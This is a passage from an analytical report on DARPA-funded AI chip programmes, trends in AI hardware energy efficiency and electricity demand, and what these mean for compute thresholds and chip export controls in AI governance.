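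Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) describes the chip as a prototype, seven years after the transfer began. Meanwhile, companies have sold stacked chips made differently. Jiang and colleagues cite AMD's Zen 4 processors as an example of bonding two finished chips face to face, with connections about a thousandth of a millimetre apart. Building one layer on another allows much denser connections, but they consider it more costly and less mature.

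### ScaleAI and the search for fielded uses

The Defense Department is now funding another attempt at the same transfer. Its list of AI hardware projects includes $6.7 million for ScaleAI, the Stanford-led project that aims for a 100-fold improvement over commercial CPUs and GPUs. The team plans to combine specialised AI chiplets, some of them with nanotube transistors and resistive memory stacked on silicon. It then plans to pass the hardware to defence companies and establish the 3D process at a US foundry.

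ScaleAI very probably descends from 3DSoC, though the list mentions neither DARPA nor ERI. The materials and the university are the same. *Three Dimensional Monolithic System on a Chip (3DSoC)* (Shulaker, Chandrakasan and colleagues) lists Stanford's Subhasish Mitra among the investigators, and Mitra also led the study of the 2025 chip. A researcher on that study calls the limits on memory and miniaturisation a "deadly combination", as does the ScaleAI entry. The entry does not name its lead researcher, so the link is an inference from shared methods and phrases.

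The entry describes a 3D process of this kind in a US foundry as a future "world-first capability". If that is accurate, 3DSoC proved that SkyWater could make such chips but did not establish a production process. The same list includes $7.9 million for the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where DARPA had funded memristor research, to move analogue memristors into commercial foundries. It describes the lack of this technology in industry as the greatest obstacle to using memristors.

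RTML's documented uses are in research and teaching. The papers on VeriGOOD-ML, Gemmini and SODA describe simulations, FPGA tests and prototype chips, not equipment in service. It is unclear whether any fielded system contains a circuit from one of these generators, and published papers are a poor guide because defence contractors seldom disclose which design tools they used. A generator can also affect a product indirectly, for example if an engineer learns from its code and then designs a different chip.

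### Putting joules into the objective

Most ERI teams tried to reduce the energy used by a given computation. In Mapping Machine Learning to Physics (ML2P), which DARPA announced in September 2025 (*Energy-aware machine learning*, 2025), researchers are to consider energy when choosing the computation itself. The programme manager, McShea, criticises TOPS/W in slides for applicants (*Mapping Machine Learning to Physics (ML2P)*, 2025), partly because vendors can pick a favourable batch size and leave out the temperature and voltage. ML2P teams are to measure joules directly, for training as well as inference.

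Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's answers are. ML2P makes energy a second quantity to minimise. McShea leaves the method of combining the two open, but the simplest is a weighted sum,

$$S = L + \lambda E$$

where *L* is the loss, *E* the energy and *λ* the price that the designer puts on energy. Suppose a team has four models for recognising objects from a drone. For simplicity, *L* is the percentage of images a model gets wrong, *E* is in millijoules per image, and the lowest score wins.

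| Model | Errors | Energy | Score, λ = 0.05 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20 mJ | **6.0** | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| B | 6% | 8 mJ | 6.4 | **10.0** | 22.0 |
| C | 9% | 9 mJ | 9.5 | 13.5 | 27.0 |
| D | 12% | 2 mJ | 12.1 | 13.0 | **16.0** |

A drone with power to spare would carry model A, while one that needs more range would carry B or D. DARPA uses this trade-off as an example on the programme's page. C is never the best choice because B makes fewer mistakes and uses less energy. The other three lie on the Pareto frontier, where greater accuracy requires more energy.

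Minimizing a weighted sum can miss good compromises. A fifth model with 10% errors at 5.5 millijoules would also lie on the frontier, since it uses less energy than B and makes fewer mistakes than D. But it would not have the lowest score at any value of *λ*. At *λ* = 1, for example, it scores 15.5, while B and D both score 14. A team that wants such a model has to use another method, such as finding the most accurate model that uses at most 6 millijoules.

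The search gets harder because choices interact. A change that saves energy on a GPU may save none on an FPGA, and developers usually discard the reasons for earlier choices when they move a model to new hardware. ML2P teams are to keep a machine-readable record of how each choice of data, algorithm, training method and hardware affects energy. To show that such moves matter, McShea cites a trained model whose inference time fell from 9.6 microseconds on a GPU to 1.35 on an FPGA with the same accuracy. The energy saving could be larger or smaller than this saving in time.

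By the end of the 24-month programme, teams are supposed to predict energy use with 99% accuracy on selected data sets. They are also supposed to close more than half the gap between today's energy use and a calculated minimum, without losing accuracy. If a model takes 10 joules and the minimum is 2, the gap is 8, so it would have to use less than 6. Halving energy use would meet this target whenever the minimum is above zero. A saving of that size is modest compared with the gains DARPA has sought from new hardware, but it would apply to machines people already own. McShea's schedule puts the first results in the last three months of 2026.

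### Replacing the transistor

Fast and Curious, which DARPA opened in early 2026, is far more ambitious. DARPA wants logic devices 100 to 1,000 times as energy-efficient as CMOS transistors, with no loss of performance. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports two phases of 18 months each. Researchers would first show that a new device can do digital logic, then combine many such devices into larger circuits.

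The $CV^2$ rule shows why this is difficult. If the capacitance stays the same, a 100-fold saving requires 1/10 of the voltage, and a 1,000-fold saving about 1/32. A circuit that runs at 0.7 volts would have to work at 0.07 or 0.02 volts, and ordinary transistors cannot switch off properly at such low voltages. Each device's output must also be strong enough to switch the next devices. A CMOS gate typically drives three to seven others, and a device too weak to do that would need amplifiers, which also use energy. DARPA also wants the devices to be compatible with existing chip manufacturing.

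By Amdahl's law, even logic that used no energy would only double the efficiency of a system that spends half its energy on external memory and power conversion. The gain would be greater if the new devices also lowered the voltage on the chip's long wires.

These two programmes suggest that, after ERI's first years, DARPA still thought that nobody could reliably predict how much energy a model would use and that CMOS was running out of room for improvement. OPTIMA, which began earlier, in December 2023, aimed to reduce the energy used to move data to and from memory. A new solicitation is weak evidence that earlier work failed, because DARPA exists to fund problems that others find too risky, and its programme managers have an incentive to describe the problems they want to fund as urgent.

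### How much credit belongs to DARPA

OpenROAD is the best case for giving DARPA a large share of the credit. Companies that sell layout software for up to $1 million a copy have little reason to fund a free alternative, and few universities could have spent $17.2 million on one. Andrew Kahng, who led the project, says it raised open-source design tools from "toy" status to something people take seriously. The tape-outs and measured chips support his claim, though he is not a neutral judge.

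DARPA also funds researchers, whose work may appear years later in places that programme records don't cover. According to VLSI Symposium records, Tathagata Srimani and Robert Radway of Stanford co-wrote an earlier paper on SkyWater's nanotube process with Shulaker, Mitra and a SkyWater engineer. By 2025 both had become professors elsewhere and were still working on such chips. Naveen Verma's company EnCharge AI also came out of a similarly long period of university research. A count of commercial products when ERI's first programmes ended would have missed most of this work.

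The case against DARPA is strongest for the chips that companies sell in large numbers. Google had put its own TPUs into data centres before ERI began, and NVIDIA was already selling GPUs for neural networks. Both companies could pay for new designs with the sales or savings from previous ones, so RTML's $10 million would not have changed their plans much. Intel was also using chiplets before CHIPS started in August 2017. Shumarayev reports in another set of slides that Intel had shipped chiplet-based Stratix 10 FPGAs since 2016. DARPA did not give Intel the idea of using chiplets, but it may have persuaded Intel to open its interface to others sooner, or helped smaller companies such as Jariet to use it.

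Dates and names can show that DARPA's money came before a result and reached the people who produced it, but not what those people would have done without the money. Without CHIPS, for example, Intel and its partners might have agreed on a chiplet standard a year later, or never. The documented history would be the same either way, but DARPA's contribution would be a one-year speedup in the first case and the existence of the standard in the second.

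OpenROAD, AIB and 3DSoC are easy to trace because universities and companies publicised their progress. ERI included more than 20 programmes, and a project that produced nothing would have received little publicity. These three fairly successful cases are therefore weak evidence of the average return on ERI's money.

A better test would compare teams that DARPA funded with teams it narrowly rejected, and count the chips, companies and widely used tools each group had produced after ten years. DARPA presumably has the scores needed to identify the rejected teams. But in a programme the size of IDEA, with 11 teams, a single unusual success like OpenROAD could decide the result.

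## What industry trends mean for AI governance

AI hardware does more work per joule every year. Industry-wide figures cannot isolate DARPA's contribution, but they show how fast efficiency is improving and whether AI uses less electricity as a result. This matters to governments because they now regulate AI partly by how much computation a developer uses and which chips a buyer can get.

### Efficiency and power since 2019

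Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the AI industry, estimated in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubles every two years. An earlier Epoch AI analysis gave machine-learning GPUs a doubling time of three years, or 26% a year, so the rate depends on the choice of chips and dates. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU for data centres, reaches a peak of up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule (1.4 TOPS/W), counting the chip alone.

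In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied whole installations, including cooling and power conversion. They collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. They calculated efficiency by dividing the chips' total advertised peak speed by the power the site required, which they estimated if the owner had not published a figure.

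| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 2.5-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold |
| Speed of each chip | 1.6-fold |
| Power | 2.0-fold |
| Operations per joule | 1.34-fold |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold |

Efficiency and power use both rose, but power use rose much faster. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in speed came from drawing more power and 30% from using it more efficiently.

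The efficiency trend is less certain than the table suggests. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the leading machines improved less than the trend implies. Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, needed 13 megawatts. xAI's Colossus, which led in March 2025, was over 50 times as fast and needed about 300 megawatts, 23 times as much. Operations per joule therefore rose two- to threefold in six years, while the fitted trend would give about sixfold.

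Newer data agree better with the trend. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in power capacity. Computing capacity has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power capacity 2.3-fold, so operations per joule must have risen by about 43% a year.

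### Better algorithms

Better hardware reduces the energy used per operation, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites two studies of image classifiers. The first found that the computation needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet fell by 97.7% in seven years. The second found that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

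Such studies need one test that stays useful for years, but language models tend to reach top marks on a new test within months or years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) therefore puts the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on a single scale. If models A and B took one test and B and C took another, we can use B's results to compare A with C. The paper's estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

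If the computation needed to train a model to a fixed standard keeps halving every nine months, it falls about 2.5-fold a year. If hardware also becomes 1.34 times as energy-efficient each year, the energy needed for that training falls about 3.4-fold a year, mostly because of better software.

Gains look larger still when a vendor chooses the measure. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that text generation per megawatt has improved a million-fold over six generations of the company's chips. It also claims a gain of up to 50-fold on one language model between the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its successor, Blackwell. At 40% a year, a 50-fold gain would take more than 11 years. NVIDIA counts improvements in memory, links between chips and number formats as well as arithmetic, so delivered efficiency can rise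 much faster than peak efficiency, but the 50-fold figure is a best case.

### Electricity demand

According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. The agency projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand, and that AI-focused sites will triple their use. Use would then grow by about 14% a year overall and 25% a year at AI-focused sites. Both rates are below those of 2025, partly because chips, grid connections and electrical equipment are in short supply.

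The IEA also reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Simple text answers now use so little energy that replacing every conventional web search with one would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But generating a video, or running an agent through a long series of steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple answer.

### Rebound, or growth that would have come anyway

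A rebound effect occurs when efficiency makes something cheaper and people respond by using more of it. Suppose the cost and the energy of a task both fall by a factor *g*, and use rises by a factor $g^{\varepsilon}$, where *ε* is the price elasticity of demand. Total energy then changes by a factor of

$$\frac{g^{\varepsilon}}{g} = g^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

If *ε* is below 1, part of the energy saving remains, but if it is above 1, greater efficiency raises total energy use. Mytton makes the same point about AI in *AI data center energy in 2026*, writing that when demand is elastic, cheaper inference increases total usage even as energy per task falls.

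The growth in AI's electricity use in 2025 is consistent with two quite different explanations. According to the IEA, energy per task fell tenfold and AI-focused data centres used 1.5 times as much electricity, so they did about 15 times as much work if the mix of tasks stayed the same. An elasticity of about 1.2 would explain all of the growth in work as rebound from the efficiency gain. But the IEA also reports that the main model providers tripled their active users. If those users would have come anyway, an elasticity of 0.7 is enough, because $10^{0.7}$ is about 5 and three times 5 is 15. In that case, electricity use would have tripled without the efficiency gain, so efficiency cut it in half.

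Pilz, Sanders and colleagues cite a study of traditional scientific supercomputers in which the most efficient machines improved 1.31-fold a year, almost exactly the AI rate. The speed of the largest traditional machine grew only 1.45-fold a year, which implies that its power use rose by about 11% a year, compared with 100% for AI supercomputers. This is approximate because the two rates cover different periods. Similar efficiency gains without a boom in investment went with much slower growth in power use.

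The leading AI supercomputers owned by companies became 2.7 times as fast each year, while those owned by governments and universities became 1.9 times as fast. Both groups could buy more efficient chips, but companies' budgets grew faster. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues attribute the growth in AI supercomputers mainly to a surge in investment.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it at 300 megawatts for four years would cost about $840 million, or 11% of the combined total. Doubling its energy efficiency would therefore save only about 5%, which cannot explain yearly doubling. Hardware improvements have lowered the cost of computing more. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys rose about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025.

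Efficiency matters more where electricity is physically scarce. An owner with a 300-megawatt connection and plenty of money will probably use all of it whatever chips are available, so better chips provide more computation but don't save energy. At Summit's efficiency, a machine as fast as Colossus would have needed at least 650 megawatts, which xAI might not have been able to get. Efficiency also has a slower, indirect effect, because cheaper computation leads to more capable models, which attract more users and investment.

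Most of the recent growth in power use would therefore probably have happened without the gains in energy efficiency, at least until sites ran out of power. The size of the rebound is still unknown. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet warn that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigour, and they consider even the best-understood effects deeply uncertain. Efficiency gains have clearly not reduced AI's total electricity use so far, but that doesn't mean AI would use less electricity if chips were less efficient.

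### Why governments count operations and chips

Regulators would like to identify dangerous models before anyone uses them, but nobody can tell what a model will be able to do from its design. The amount of computation used in training is a rough proxy, since Epoch AI finds that it correlates with test performance. Developers can also calculate it in advance. Large amounts of computation also require many chips, which governments can count or stop at the border.

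The European Union's AI Act directly uses training computation to classify models. Under its main threshold, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP counts as posing systemic risk (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Its developer then has to assess risks, test for dangerous abilities, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A lower figure of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German trade magazine.

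These duties were in force in late 2026. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the change did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says those obligations began in August 2025 and enforcement began a year later.

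The United States had planned a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, but never enforced it. The Commerce Department formally rescinded the framework in an interim rule issued on 16 November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect three days later. The rule controls chips, not models, and aims to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot import.

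According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply covered chips to any data centre that will give companies from China, Russia or about 20 other places access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". Linked data centres count together towards this limit. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The public has 60 days to comment, so the terms may change.

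Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s.

### What better efficiency changes in a training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on chips that do 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at peak, draw 700 watts and achieve 40% of their peak speed. The energy is

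$$\frac{10^{25}}{0.4 \times 10^{15}} \times 700 = 1.75 \times 10^{13}\ \text{joules}$$

or about 4.9 gigawatt-hours. With 10,000 chips, the run takes 29 days. If new chips are ten times as energy-efficient at the same speed, the energy falls to about 0.5 gigawatt-hours. The run still takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 29 days, and the number of chips and their TPP do not change either. Neither the European threshold nor the American limit depends on joules.

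The saving for the whole site would be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for about 40% of the power in AI data centres, so the whole site would use about 12 gigawatt-hours for the original run. If only the chips improved, it would still use almost 8 gigawatt-hours. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because chips that give off less heat need less cooling.

With a tenfold better algorithm, a developer can train an equally capable model with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and the model might then escape the stricter duties. Cheaper hardware doesn't change the FLOP count for each model, but it lets more developers afford the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needed to reach the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many qualifying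 models or raise the threshold over time.

A company could run 750 of these chips without exceeding the American limit. At 40% of peak speed, they would do 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second and take about 13 months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough to train a model that the EU regards as a systemic risk. They would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about the amount that *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives for recent frontier models.

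### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown offer a simple model of who gains from efficiency. An investment of *i* dollars buys a number of operations $b = f_h(i)$, where $f_h$ describes the price of hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance $p = f_a(b)$, where $f_a$ describes the quality of the algorithms. Together they give

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys higher performance (the performance effect), which helps the largest developers as well as everyone else.

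Suppose that building a model with capability X costs $2 billion today, and that improvements in hardware and algorithms together divide that cost by three every year. A leading company spends $1 billion on each model and a smaller one spends $10 million.

| Year | Cost of X | Who can train a model with X | What the leader's $1 billion would have cost in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 billion | Nobody | $1 billion |
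| 1 | $667 million | The leader | $3 billion |
| 3 | $74 million | The leader | $27 billion |
| 5 | $8 million | Both | $243 billion |

The smaller company gets X four years after the leader, which by then can train far better models. In general, the delay in years is the logarithm of the ratio between the budgets divided by the logarithm of the annual gain. A hundredfold difference in budget gives a delay of 4.2 years if the annual gain is threefold, but 2 years if it is tenfold. Faster progress doesn't change the leader's advantage in computation, but it shortens the time anyone has to prepare before X spreads.

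AI models have become cheaper to train and run. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of what GPT-3 had cost two years earlier. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running a model to reach a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

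Pilz, Heim and Brown's basic model assumes that everyone's budget stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods and that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. They then relax each assumption. Leading companies have increased their budgets much faster than others, keep their best algorithms secret and in some cases design their own chips, all of which widens their lead. But a company can publish its model's weights, or a spy can steal them, and other people then get the capability without paying for training.

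Published weights now seem to matter more than cheaper training in spreading AI capabilities. In October 2026, the best model with public weights was only six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tests, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If training costs fall threefold a year, they would drop by less than half in that time. The basic model of falling training costs therefore describes the direction of change well but is a poor guide to how long only a few actors will have a dangerous capability.

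The model has other weaknesses. The leader's advantage shrinks if performance hits a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits, where better systems stopped being more useful years ago. Some dangerous tools also need little computation. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and took only about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, 100,000 times less than the European threshold for systemic risk. They warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Finally, the model concerns training, whereas newer systems also become more capable by doing more computation each time they answer.

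### Inference outside data centres

DARPA's work on high-performance AI matters for governance mainly because of small devices. Very low-power chips, such as those OPTIMA is meant to produce, would make it easier to run a trained model on a drone or a phone. The export rule's main threshold applies to data centres, and training thresholds don't depend on where a model runs.

Snorkel AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, describes a study of models small enough to run on local hardware. The models answered 88.7% of single-question chat and reasoning queries correctly. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. A data-centre GPU was still 1.5 times as efficient as a laptop chip running the same model. The products were ordinary commercial ones, and the study does not connect them with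 DARPA.

DARPA's analogue chips may speed up the shift toward running models on devices, but this is an inference that depends on whether the chips reach their targets and whether their memory can hold a useful language model. If they do, the effect on control over how models are used could be considerable. A company that offers its model over the internet can refuse a request or cut off a customer, but nobody can do either when the model runs on a device with no connection.

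Efficient chips could also make data centres harder to detect. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The 750 chips in the American limit draw 525 kilowatts. Equally fast chips that were ten times as efficient would draw about 50 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary commercial buildings. Power readings would then be less useful for finding data centres, though counting imported chips would still work. Counting is already difficult, and Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

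### Cheaper design and scarce factories

Automatic chip design, which RTML and IDEA pursued, could let more countries and companies design their own accelerators and rely less on NVIDIA. That would weaken export controls only if they could also get the chips made. Leading data-centre chips need advanced manufacturing processes that few factories offer. The November rule also covers this stage by changing the conditions under which factories may export advanced chips to designers in restricted countries. High-bandwidth memory is scarce too, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

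Huawei's position suggests that good chip designers are not enough. The company designs its own Ascend AI chips, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. Limited access to advanced chip factories is a likely reason, but the comparison doesn't prove it, since Huawei may have spent less or spread its chips over more sites.

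If manufacturing remains the bottleneck, free design tools will mostly help people who want modest chips for narrow uses. Such chips could matter to an army but would contribute little to training a frontier model. There is no documented case of DARPA's design tools helping anyone get around an export control.

### Operations that do not fit the rules

A literal count of floating-point operations would be close to zero for some of the hardware DARPA funded. Examples are an analogue memory array, a HyDDENN network, which avoids multiply-accumulate steps, and PEACH's photonic reservoir, which computes with light.

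Regulators could measure computation on analogue and photonic hardware by counting the digital operations that would give the same result. This is easy for an analogue column with 256 cells, which is equivalent to 256 multiply-accumulates (MACs), or 512 operations. It is much harder for a photonic reservoir, because a detailed simulation of the light would give a very different count from a crude one.

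Low precision is already common, and the two kinds of rule treat it differently. TPP adjusts for precision by multiplying by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Training thresholds in FLOP usually don't adjust for it. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues note that the main database of AI models also records training computation without regard to precision. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can do twice as many operations in the same time on chips with the same total TPP. In the earlier example, the 750 chips would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about six and a half months instead of 13.

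TPP is also incomplete because it measures peak arithmetic but not memory. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 must come from sources such as memory, connections and software. A chip with its memory stacked on the processor, the goal of 3DSoC, could be much better at generating text than a conventional chip with the same TPP.

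The problem is still hypothetical for analogue hardware. Most of this hardware runs networks that have already been trained, and no frontier developer is known to have trained a large model on it.

### Whether governing through computing power still works

The German article calls the FLOP threshold structurally weak because FLOP are a poor measure of what a model can do, and an efficient design below the threshold may develop more dangerous abilities than a wasteful one just above it. The evidence on algorithms supports this objection. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every nine months, an ability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today will take a tenth of that in two and a half years. Lowering the threshold to match would cover more and more developers, eventually including universities and hobbyists.

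Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that AI abilities spread, but argue that new ones usually appear first in the models of the largest investors. Overseeing those few companies can therefore address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". This remains true as efficiency improves if the leaders use the savings to train larger models, as they have so far. A frontier training run uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times as much as the example above. Finishing it in 29 days takes 100,000 chips and about 175 megawatts for the whole site. Even with chips ten times as efficient, the site would need roughly 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a grid operator or a satellite. Epoch AI, a private group that works largely from public information, already tracks an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity across 86 sites.

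That visibility could decline if developers spread a single training run over many smaller sites, which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues expect some to do as power runs short. The American rule covers such cases by counting linked data centres together, but someone still has to find out that they are linked.

Governments can thus reasonably use computing power to decide whose new models deserve scrutiny, provided that they revise the thresholds. Restricting computing power mainly delays the spread of an existing ability rather than preventing it, and the six- to seven-month gap in cybersecurity suggests that the delay may be shorter than the cost of training would imply.
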